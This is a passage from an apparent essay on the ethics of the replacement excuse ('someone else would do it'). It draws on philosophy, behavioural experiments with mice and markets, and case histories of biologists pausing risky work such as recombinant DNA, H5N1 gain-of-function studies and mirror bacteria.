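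The principle is a good answer to Marta's remark that forty people worked on the system and she only did the maps, but not to the excuse that someone else would do the work. If more bandits are waiting to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who stays at home saves no beans.

Someone who refuses might still do some good by setting an example. Glover suggests that acts of moral independence help to weaken social pressure. Williams was more doubtful about George, who is not in a public position and whose colleagues have probably made up their minds already. He also observed that people accept very implausible claims about such side effects when these lead to the respectable answer, so someone who wants to refuse a job can rationalise too. The effect of an example also depends on who hears of it. Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, so his example could hardly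 have encouraged them to follow him.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to careers. He argued that many people who want to do good should take a well-paid job and give away much of their pay. A charity that loses one good applicant can usually hire another who is nearly as good, so the applicant adds less than she thinks. But a banker who gives away half her salary makes a difference, because whoever would have had her job probably wouldn't have done the same. MacAskill extended the argument to some careers that people consider harmful, because much of the harm would happen whoever held the post.

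The reasoning has to apply to the good a person does at work as well as the harm. If Marta thinks the company could easily find someone else to write its mapping software, she should also ask whether it could find someone else to strengthen its review board.

### Working out the difference one person makes

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes part and what would happen otherwise. Let H1 be the harm if she takes the job, H2 the harm if a replacement takes it, H0 the harm if the post stays empty, and q the chance that the employer fills it. The harm she adds is then:

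H1 − [qH2 + (1 − q)H0]

The part in square brackets is the expected harm if she turns the job down. H0 usually isn't zero, because the rest of the laboratory carries on without her.

Suppose that H1 is 100, H2 is 95, H0 is 60 and q is 0.9. If she refuses, the expected harm is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5, so by accepting she adds 8.5, which is far less than 100 but more than zero. Of that, 4.5 (0.9 × 5) comes from her being slightly more harmful than her replacement. The other 4 comes from the one-in-ten chance that nobody else would have filled the post, in which case her refusal would have prevented 40 units of harm.

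George's case is different because his rival is keener. If H1 is 100, H2 is 105 and q is 1, the result is 100 − 105, or −5, so George reduces the harm by taking the job. People who say it makes no difference whether they do the work assume that q is 1 and that H2 equals H1, which gives zero.

The table keeps H1 at 100 and H0 at 60, and changes only the two guesses about what would happen if she refused.

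| Harm if a replacement takes the job (H2) | Chance that someone fills the post (q) | Harm she adds |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.5 | 22.5 |
| 95 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 105 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 105 | 1 | −5 |

With q at 0.9, raising H2 from 95 to 105 turns a harm of 8.5 into a slight benefit, so the answer can depend on whether she imagines a stranger to be a little better or a little worse than herself. She will probably never meet this person, and if she takes the job, nobody will find out what the stranger would have done in it. The plausible case that Kunda thought people need is easy to make here and very hard to refute, and the person making it usually wants the job.

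Some facts do help in judging how likely it is that someone else would do the work. An employer with two hundred qualified applicants will fill the post, while one that has been advertising for a year may not. A routine job is easier to fill than one that depends on a rare idea. Martin Sherwin based his objection to Bethe on this difference.

The rival's other options matter too. The older chemist assumes that George would keep the zealous young man out of weapons research, but if a second weapons laboratory is hiring, the rival may go there, and both will work on weapons. George reduces the harm only if his rival ends up doing something less dangerous, so H1 should include whatever the rival does instead, which George is even less likely to know.

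### Hard to replace when asking for a rise

Marta's new employer doubled her salary. Companies don't usually do that for someone they could easily replace, so the offer is some evidence that the next candidate would be less capable or would take a long time to find. If the next candidate were less capable, the company would have a worse system for locating phones, including journalists' phones, and H2 would be lower than H1. If finding someone took a long time, q would be lower, at least for a while. Marta would be inconsistent if she told her manager she was hard to replace and then told her friends that anyone could do the work.

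The two claims can be consistent. Pay may be high because programmers are scarce in general, and a company willing to pay that much could hire one away from another firm. Marta might also be hard to replace as a programmer and still be right that her replacement would have fewer scruples. This is the stronger version of the excuse, and the one Williams gave to the older chemist. But her salary is evidence of her skill, and she would need separate evidence that she is more scrupulous than her replacement and that her scruples affect what the company sells.

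Governments and companies use the stronger version as well. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Boris Johnson, then a British minister, opposing a motion in 2016 to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He said that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place and supply arms "with nothing like the same compunctions". Some AI companies similarly argue that careful developers should stay at the forefront because less careful ones would otherwise take the lead. Both predictions may be accurate, but Johnson's would justify selling arms only if British scruples changed which arms were sold or how the buyers used them.

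### Refusing whatever the result of the sum

Williams didn't dispute that George accepting the job would lead to a better outcome. He objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that utilitarianism has no room for this idea.

He compared George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though he didn't think it was obvious. So he didn't hold that people should refuse to take part in harm whatever the consequences. But George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Williams thought it absurd to demand that he drop it whenever other people's plans change which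 choice has the best outcome, because that would turn him into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result. He called this an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense of being a whole person.

A utilitarian could try to account for this by counting George's misery at the laboratory as a harm. Williams replied that George would be miserable because he already thinks the work is wrong. If George came to see his objection as merely an unpleasant feeling, he would have little reason to give it weight.

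George's integrity doesn't help the people his rival's weapons might kill. Williams considered the charge that such a refusal is squeamish and self-indulgent, and replied that this charge can persuade only someone who already sees the matter as a utilitarian does. He may be right, but the victims' interests don't depend on anyone's theory. If George could be confident of preventing thousands of deaths by taking the job, his case would start to look like Jim's.

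Few people accept the replacement excuse whenever it is true. Falk and colleagues note that German doctors at Auschwitz, who selected which prisoners would be killed immediately, often told the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton that the "horrible machinery would go on" without them. They were probably right, and hardly anyone thinks it excused them. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

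The view that complicity matters in itself also has a practical advantage. Someone who won't make nerve gas under any circumstances doesn't need to guess what a rival would do, so she has fewer chances to guess in her own favour. But the view doesn't settle how close to the harm is too close, since a payroll clerk at George's laboratory also helps it run. Still, when the estimated benefit of taking a harmful job is small and rests on a guess about a stranger, it seems wiser to give more weight to the objection to doing the work than to the guess.

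### Eight people and eight mice

Economists call a person *pivotal* if her choice alone determines whether something happens. Falk and colleagues tested what people do when they are less likely to be pivotal. They offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, €10 each for agreeing to have a healthy young mouse gassed. Participants read a description and saw a video of the killing. Of the 124 who each decided whether one mouse would die, 46.0% took the money.

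The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone chose at the same time. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, but all eight mice would die if even one member agreed. In these groups, 58.6% of participants took the money, and every mouse died.

The number of mice that died is weak evidence that being in a group made people behave worse. If people in groups had behaved like those who decided alone, 54% would have refused, and the chance of all eight members of a group refusing would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7%. Almost all the mice would therefore still have died under this rule. The effect of being in a group is the rise in the share who did not refuse, from 46.0% to 58.6%. This is modest, and with this many participants the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

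A second experiment found a similar effect. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer, and 39.7% of those who decided alone kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, after learning that someone had cancelled the donations, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. It hardly changed among people who decided alone.

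Participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were more willing to take the money, but they weren't deceiving themselves about how replaceable they were to justify taking it. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 people with no stake in the charity experiment to estimate the chance of being pivotal, and their guesses were about the same as the participants'. Both groups greatly overestimated the chance, which was about 0.2%, so knowing the true figure would have given the participants an even better excuse.

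Many of them may therefore have had a sound reason, at least if only consequences matter, because turning down €10 saves no mice if they will die anyway. The experiment doesn't show whether a participant would accept the same reasoning from a stranger, or only when it earned her €10. Of the participants who were certain that their choice would make no difference, 17.9% still turned down the money, a refusal Williams would have understood.

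In another version of the charity experiment, the eight members of each group chose in turn and could see what the others had done. Of the people who went first, 43.3% took the money, about the same share as when people decided alone. In the second round, 76.7% did. Most of those who had acted generously in the first round had seen someone after them cancel the donation. An engineer who once turned down a harmful project and then watched it go ahead might also conclude that refusing makes no difference.

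The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have gassed, and those that participants spared were allowed to live. Had they known this, even the people who decided alone could have said that their mouse would have died anyway, but the experimenters told them only afterwards.

### When another trader can take the deal

In the mouse experiment, several people could take the money at once, so nobody took anyone else's place. Markets are closer to a job that only one person can have. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), buyers and sellers could make money by trading, but every trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and each cancelled donation was worth about €1.50, according to the paper's earlier 2020 version.

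Ziegler and colleagues looked at how many people in three kinds of market tried to make trades that would earn them almost nothing but still cancel a donation. In the first, each trader could buy or sell only one unit, so staying out could reduce the total number of trades, and 16% tried to make such trades. In the second, a larger market with a limit of three units per trader, staying out had a similar effect, and 32% tried. In the third, any trader could serve the whole market, so the others could make all the trades that one person turned down, and 83% tried.

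A few ruthless traders can't explain why 83% of all participants took part in the unrestricted market, though they might have produced most of the harm. Ziegler and colleagues also ran the market using only people with fairly average scruples, who knew this about each other, and the result was just as bad. In another version, they showed some traders information from earlier sessions that led them to expect more trading by others, and those traders traded more themselves. This is good evidence that believing they are replaceable causes people to trade, rather than being a justification they think of afterwards.

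The traders went against a norm that they still accepted, much as Bethe did with the hydrogen bomb. Of 1,022 participants, 841 said it was socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF, and they rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three kinds of market.

The earlier version of the paper also reports that, after trading in the less restricted markets, people underestimated the other traders' morals. They had watched nearly everyone cancel donations and didn't allow enough for the others having the same excuse. This could also happen in a laboratory or a company. If every engineer stays because she thinks the others would do the work without her, each will see colleagues who seem to have no objection. Her estimate of q will be right as long as nobody leaves, but it may be too high if many of her colleagues are waiting for someone else to leave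 first.

### Whether a social norm can block the excuse

The economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir have studied whether people stop using the excuse that someone else would do it when there is a clear social norm against the act. Their claims have become more cautious. In the summary of a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling said that the possibility of being replaced doesn't affect what people do if there is a clear norm against an action. The 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported "a clear pattern" in which people didn't use the excuse where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so instead. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm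 can limit the effect of the excuse.

The other results make the weaker wording easier to defend. Ziegler and colleagues found that most participants thought it was wrong to take the money from UNICEF, but the great majority still traded when others could replace them. A shared opinion that something is wrong therefore does not always stop people from doing it. Perhaps a norm works better when people expect others to obey it too, or when somebody is watching. The experiments also differed in many other ways, such as whether people were trading in a market at all, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

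If norms do limit the excuse, it matters which group's norms they are. A chemist whose old classmates would be appalled by work on nerve gas may feel differently after five years among colleagues who consider such work a public service.

### How the excuse changes beliefs about other people

Most of these experiments measured what people did when others really could take their place. The German economists Alexander Danzer and Matthias Holzmann instead tested whether merely suggesting the excuse would affect people. Their preliminary draft, *Excuse My Behavior* (2025), describes a survey of about 2,400 adults chosen to represent the German population. Holzmann's dissertation, *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), gives a fuller analysis.

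Participants chose between an ordinary and an organic cotton shirt, between apples from New Zealand and Germany, and between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. The choices were hypothetical, but for one participant in five, the researchers gave one of the three real consequences, either paying out the money saved on the cheaper option or donating to reduce carbon emissions. One group read only the prices and emissions. A second group also read neutral facts, such as that other people were facing the same decision. A third group read these facts and a replacement excuse, for example that the flight would take place anyway and someone else might take it instead. A fourth group read the facts and a "waste excuse", for example that the seat might otherwise stay empty.

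Compared with reading only prices and emissions, reading the replacement excuse raised the share of people choosing the ordinary shirt by 7.2 percentage points and the share choosing the flight by 6.7 points. It had no clear effect on the choice of apples. But the neutral facts also raised the share choosing the ordinary shirt, by 4.6 points, and Holzmann found no significant difference between the replacement excuse and the neutral facts. People may have worked out the excuse for themselves once they knew that other customers wanted the same things. The waste excuse had larger effects, between 8 and 12 points, which exceeded those of the neutral facts.

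The researchers also asked participants how many others they thought would choose each option. In the dissertation, people who read the replacement excuse gave a clearly higher estimate only for the flight, by 3.6 points. The draft had also reported a small rise for the shirt, on weak evidence. Even the flight result is ambiguous, because the excuse itself suggested that others might fly, which may have been enough to raise people's estimates.

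The waste excuse is better evidence of self-serving belief. It implied that other people might not buy the product, so a reader who took it at face value should have lowered her estimate. Instead, estimates rose for all three products, by between 4 and 6 points. Holzmann suggests that people who had chosen selfishly wanted to think others were doing the same. They may also have used their own choice as a clue to what others would choose, which they could do without wanting to excuse themselves.

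Most participants overestimated how many others would make the harmful choice. On average, for example, they guessed that 53% of people would choose the flight, when 35% did. In a follow-up one to two weeks later, the researchers told some participants the real figures, but this did not reduce the effect of the waste excuse on their choices. Telling an engineer that fewer people than she thinks would take her job may therefore be of limited use.

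Another experiment in the dissertation found that replacement can happen even if nobody plans around it. Holzmann set up a small market for products that caused carbon emissions, in which a second person could buy what the first left unbought. Total purchases rose, mainly because the second buyers bought these leftover products. The first buyers didn't buy much more themselves, even though they could have reasoned that someone else would buy the rest. They seem to have been reluctant to take everything.

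### From the laboratory to a career

These experiments suggest that many people are more willing to do something they consider wrong if they think it will happen anyway. This is probably also true of people choosing a job, and some software engineers do give this reason for the jobs they apply for. The size of the effect may differ, however, because the participants stood to gain only small sums, mostly decided within minutes, and never had to explain themselves to anyone. A chemist who takes a weapons job has to explain it to her family and old friends for years. That may hold her back, though her pay also gives her a far stronger motive than €10.

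The biggest difference between the experiment and a career is who works out what would happen if a person refused. In the mouse experiment, participants knew the exact rule that decided whether their choice mattered. The harm was the same whoever agreed to the killing (H2 equalled H1), so nobody could claim that she would do it more responsibly than someone else. In a career, the person who wants the job has to estimate all of this herself, and she can persuade herself that her replacement would be worse. The experiments therefore tested whether people act on the excuse when it is more or less true, and provide much less evidence about how often people wrongly convince themselves of it. That mistake may be more common in careers, because people have to guess much more.

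People with the strongest objections to a harmful job will often have gone elsewhere before anyone offers it to them. The remaining candidates are more likely to accept, which makes the excuse that someone else would do it more accurate in one respect. People in these jobs therefore differ from students or shoppers in general, and the average reaction of students in Bonn may be a poor guide to how a weapons chemist thinks.

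Experience could make people more or less willing to act on this argument. In the charity experiment, people became more selfish after learning that the donation had failed. They knew the truth about their own situation, whereas an engineer who accepts a job never finds out what would have happened if she had refused. Employers' records could show how often, and for how long, a post stays empty after somebody turns it down, but not how much harm would have come from a person the company never hired.

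## Biologists who continued and biologists who stopped, 1974 to 2025

The argument that someone else would do the work fails if everyone who could do it agrees to stop. Leading biologists asked their colleagues to make such an agreement about recombinant DNA in 1974 and about mirror bacteria in 2024, and a group of flu researchers made one among themselves in 2012. Over the same period, thousands of other scientists developed germ weapons for the Soviet Union, and many more did well-meant research without considering how someone might misuse it.

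*Dual-use research* is research that could be used for good or to cause serious harm. Nearly all biology fits that description, so the US government's advisory board on biosecurity defined a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern". *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* describes this as work whose results somebody could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment.

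### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment after a colleague objected. In April 1974 he met a small group of scientists at MIT, and they wrote an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* published on 26 July. They asked researchers everywhere to wait until an international meeting could assess the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium.

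According to Time's *Doomsday*, the moratorium that Berg's group asked for covered only the types of experiment the group thought most dangerous, so biologists could carry on with the rest. Nobody could check whether secret military laboratories were observing it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and a group of reporters, to discuss recombinant DNA. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. In their summary of the meeting, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), they wrote that the technique had remarkable potential for basic research. After a seven-month pause, the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should wait.

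The biologists gave up less by delaying some experiments for seven months than Rotblat did by resigning from Los Alamos, but they did have something to lose. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension from the start between safety concerns and commercial hopes. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method of gene cloning, signed Berg's letter. That November, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. The two men could pause and keep their commercial prospects because nobody expected the pause to be permanent.

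Each of them also risked losing a discovery to a rival who ignored the letter. A similar attempt had failed in 1939, when Leo Szilard tried to persuade other nuclear physicists to keep their results secret but, as *One Study, Two Paths* recounts, others published anyway. Berg had an advantage over Szilard because the people best placed to do the experiments were asking for the pause.

The epidemics that some people feared never came. In 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he had made the right decision. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he answered that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again. His doubt is understandable, since by then he was at the centre of a national controversy. But in 1974 nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, and a short delay to find out can be sensible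 even if the risk turns out to be low.

### Ken Alibek and his two oaths

In 1975, the year of the Asilomar meeting, Ken Alibek was a newly qualified doctor and a junior officer in the Soviet army. By 1988 he was second in command of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency that developed biological weapons even though the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning them. Alibek resigned in 1992, fled to the United States and described his career in the memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

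Soviet officials told their scientists that the United States would use the convention as cover to go on developing germ weapons, according to The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Had the officials been right, Alibek could have seen his work as a deterrent, much as Rotblat first saw the atomic bomb. One argument for ending the American programme was that its researchers would pioneer methods that would leak out and be copied by other states. This argument is nearly the reverse of the replacement excuse, because it implies that doing the work makes others more likely to do it too.

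Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had been "victims of our own gullibility". He had few ways to check what he was told, and NOVA Online quotes him as saying he never knew whether his information about American programmes was complete. He also had reasons to believe the official story. At 38 he was the youngest person ever to hold his post, he earned as much as a government minister, and he had privileges that most Soviet citizens could hardly imagine. But he noticed evidence against the story. In early 1988, at a meeting about arming long-range missiles with disease agents, he and three colonels discussed newspaper reports of better relations with the West and joked that such mysteries were beyond simple military men.

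In an interview reproduced by the blog Zenpundit, Alibek said that he had sworn two oaths, one as a physician to do no harm and one as an officer to protect his country by any means possible. His superiors told him that he was a defender of his country first and a physician second. Bandura called this moral justification, and it didn't require Alibek to deny that the weapons would kill people.

It doesn't fully explain his state of mind, though. He recalls that the target cities were "abstract concepts" to him, and that he cared only whether the weapons would work. He doesn't remember giving a moment's thought to the millions of people who would be killed under the plan just sketched out at the meeting. Someone who had weighed his two oaths and reluctantly put his country first would probably remember doing so. Perhaps Alibek had done that years earlier and no longer needed to, or perhaps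 his superiors had settled the question before he thought of asking it.

In December 1991 Alibek joined a delegation that toured former American weapons sites, and he says the tour convinced him that the United States had no offensive programme. He resigned soon afterwards, which suggests that he had stayed partly because he believed in an American threat. But the Soviet Union collapsed that month, and as a Kazakh in Moscow he had other reasons to reconsider his future. He says that he would have become a major general if he had stayed. He was also writing for American readers after changing sides, and might have preferred them to think he had been deceived rather than ambitious, though he may well have been both.

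### What working biologists told Dando and Rappert

Alibek knew that he was making weapons, but most biologists whose results could help somebody make one have no such intention, and many have never considered the possibility. Malcolm Dando, who worked on biological arms control, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist, held 25 seminars in university departments, 24 in the United Kingdom and one in Germany, which they described in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005). *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, added 12 seminars in the United States, seven in South Africa, four in the Netherlands and two in Finland. The British audiences averaged about 25 people, and the series eventually reached more than 2,500 people in 13 countries.

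Dando and Rappert showed slides about disputed experiments and asked whether scientists should have done them and published the results. One was an Australian study that had unexpectedly made a mouse virus more deadly. Specialists in biological weapons discussed it constantly, but in most of the British groups fewer than one person in ten had heard of it. In another experiment, Eckard Wimmer's team had built poliovirus artificially.

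Participants most often argued that such science is inevitable. One said "if Wimmer hadn't done it someone else would have done it", and another compared preventing this kind of research to stopping the sun from rising. Others said the polio experiment had been necessary to prove that it could be done, to alert governments, or to prepare defences. Many objected that controls would hinder honest researchers and that terrorists would ignore the controls. Some thought that withholding results from publication would look like a cover-up.

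Several of these are good reasons. Nobody can prepare for a danger they don't know about, and a review committee can do little about terrorists who never submit their work to it. But some of the arguments are hard to reconcile. Participants said there was no point in withholding results because they would spread anyway. They also said publishing was fairly safe because other scientists find it so hard to repeat an experiment from a paper. Each claim supports publication, but if experiments are that hard to repeat, withholding the details might do some good. Different people may have made the two claims, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Dando and Rappert learned to raise one claim whenever they heard the other.

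They also tried to challenge inevitability directly, with a slide comparing the small sums spent on many tropical diseases with the large sums available for research on likely weapon agents. If funding decides which experiments happen, no particular experiment is inevitable, at least not soon. Showing the slide tended to end the discussion. They had more success when they waited for a participant to mention funding and then asked how this fitted with what the group had said earlier.

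Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the answers, because American participants knew much more about the policy debate than the British did, yet responded in broadly the same way. Nearly all the Americans' institutions received money for research on defence against biological weapons, so the participants also had more to lose from restrictions. Of the South African groups, two strongly welcomed the proposed controls and three strongly rejected them, partly because they saw the subject as an American preoccupation.

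The audience at one of the last British seminars was mostly first-year biology students. Unlike the other audiences, they leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. The students had no grants or reputations to protect, so perhaps a career in research makes the inevitability argument more attractive. But they also knew less about how research works, and experience may have taught the older scientists that restrictions often fail. One such group is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

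The seminars show which arguments biologists readily make, but not what they would do about an experiment of their own. Biologists also have few occasions to think about that. In *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey of life scientists, 70% said they had been trained about laboratory accidents, but only 13% said they had been trained about deliberate misuse.

In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), Rappert pointed out that official reviewers had identified very few worrying cases, even though the United States had spent billions of dollars on defensive research since 2001, much of it on the sort of work most likely to cause concern. Nearly all the research may have been harmless. But the official procedures didn't specify how reviewers should weigh future benefits against future harms, so it was easy to conclude that a project was acceptable.

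### The bird flu experiments

In late 2011, two teams of virologists, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, were preparing to publish experiments that brought these arguments into the newspapers. Both had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passes between people in nature, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In December, the American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

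The virologists said they had shown that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which some experts had doubted. They expected their results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in poultry and check whether vaccines and drugs would work against them. The US government had funded the research to help prepare for a pandemic, so the virologists did not invent these reasons afterwards.

Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, replied that few countries test poultry quickly or widely enough to act on such a warning, and that vaccine makers didn't need these viruses. Above all, they feared that a laboratory accident would start the pandemic the researchers wanted to prevent. Health agencies have since used the findings to assess new strains, so the promised benefit was real, but it is much harder to say whether it justified the risk.

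On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The decision was joint, as in 1974, but Berg and his colleagues had stopped to find out whether the work was safe. The flu researchers already thought their work was important, and said they needed time to explain its benefits and to let governments discuss it. The two most disputed experiments were already finished. In March the advisory board reconsidered the papers in revised form. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, and both came out within months.

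Since then the American government has made most of the decisions about when to pause. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It lifted that pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for proposed experiments of this kind. Broader rules announced in 2024 were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one.

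### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. No one has made one, but some biologists had hoped to, out of curiosity and because it might help make long-lasting drugs.

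In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise these bacteria, which could then spread around the world with few natural enemies. The 38 authors included researchers who had held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell but "changed track" in 2023, Common Dreams reported.

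Most of the authors had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. Those who wanted to make the bacteria came to believe in the danger against their own interests, the opposite of what motivated reasoning would predict. This doesn't prove them right, and publishing a warning can also bring a scientist attention and influence. But the authors asked others to look for mistakes in their analysis and said that compelling evidence of safety would change their recommendation.

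They also considered whether careful scientists could make a weakened bacterium that would survive only in a laboratory. They rejected the idea because, once such a bacterium existed, someone else could remove the safeguards fairly easily. The flu researchers could promise to work safely, but they could not guarantee what other people would do with the method.

The scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria were giving up little of their current work, even any who had hoped to make one. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and that chemists could make the useful mirror molecules by other means. They proposed no new limits on drugs made from those molecules, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. The limits they did propose were convenient for them, but that is no reason to think those limits were wrong.

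### What made stopping possible

These cases suggest four conditions that probably each help scientists stop: the work is at an early stage, they have little invested in it, they agree about the harm, and they decide together. These conditions don't all matter in the same way.

Agreement about the harm seems to matter less for a short pause than for a permanent stop. In 1974 many biologists thought Berg's fears were exaggerated, but they could still accept that nobody had measured the risk. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence appeared, which required a much stronger case. The flu researchers never agreed with their critics about the danger, and they went back to work.

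A joint decision weakens the replacement excuse, because a scientist who stops no longer expects a rival to carry on. But scientists can only make such a decision if they are free to talk, and Rotblat was not. Alibek couldn't even tell his driver what he did. Secrecy protects a weapons programme from spies, but it also keeps its scientists from finding out how many of their colleagues have doubts.

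Scientists have usually invested little in a project at an early stage, so the effects of stage and investment are hard to separate. The first-year students in Dando and Rappert's seminar are weak evidence that investment matters. A stronger test would need scientists who had invested heavily in a project that was still far from working.

Meeting all four conditions may not be enough to stop a project. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 broadly met them, but President Truman went ahead anyway. In 1974 and 2024, by contrast, no government was publicly demanding the research that biologists wanted to stop.

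That could change if mirror bacteria become easier to make. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" gave its warning in 2024, deliberately before anyone had a "technically sweet" design to admire. Two of its co-authors, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. Many of the biologists who will have to keep to the agreement are therefore probably still students.

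## How pay and career prospects shape judgement, 1995 to 2025

The first-year biology students who favoured limits on risky research had no careers in it to protect. People who earn their living from disputed work often think better of it than outsiders do, and there are two main explanations. The job may change what they believe, or people who already approve of the work, or mind it less than others would, may be more likely to choose it, which is called sorting. The study of prison execution teams could not separate the two.

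Hiring more scrupulous people may do little to improve a harmful industry if the job changes beliefs, because the new staff may soon think like the old ones. If the industry mainly attracts people who already accept its work, scrupulous recruits may keep their scruples, but it will be hard to get them to apply.

### A motorcycle accident seen from two sides

An experimenter can test whether having a stake in a dispute changes people's beliefs by assigning the stakes at random, so that nobody chooses a side. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, did this with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony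 from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same pages. They wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much a Texas judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's figure earned a $1 bonus.

The pairs then had half an hour to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. They made offers every five minutes, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees whenever the offers didn't meet. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side owed $25,000 in fees, so both had good reason to settle.

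Some people learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made both estimates. The design was based on the idea that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards. The order shouldn't matter to an unbiased reader, but the pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Autor notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis allows for differences in what the two sides believed. Knowing one's side apparently made settlement less likely by changing how people read the evidence.

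In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) indicate how large the bias can be. In their earlier experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. They repeated the case with business students, who knew their sides from the start and played for points towards a course grade. In the 26 pairs that negotiated without special instructions, plaintiffs expected the judge to award an average of $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of the pairs never settled.

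Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning one's side first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect at all. They still counted the replication as a success, which seems generous. They also found that the weight people gave to each legal argument entirely explained the effect on settlement. This fits Kunda's view that people's wishes influence how hard they look for flaws in the evidence.

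Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, summarise earlier research in which both lawyers and students made self-serving judgements of fairness when they represented a client. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards that also found the bias. The study asked union and board representatives which other school districts were comparable with their own. Autor points out that the negotiators may have chosen their answers strategically and that they weren't randomly assigned to their sides.

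People also judge fair pay in their own favour. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which participants set a fair wage for ten hours' work, given that someone who had worked seven hours got $25. They thought $35.24 was fair when they had worked the ten hours themselves, but only $30.29 when someone else had.

These experiments show that a stake can change people's beliefs even when they get it by chance and hold it for less than an afternoon. They don't show how much a career changes them. A salary is a far larger stake than a few dollars, but an engineer also has years to come across evidence she can't explain away. Marta, though, probably read most of what she knows about phone tracking after she began to want the job, so wanting it may have influenced how she judged the evidence.

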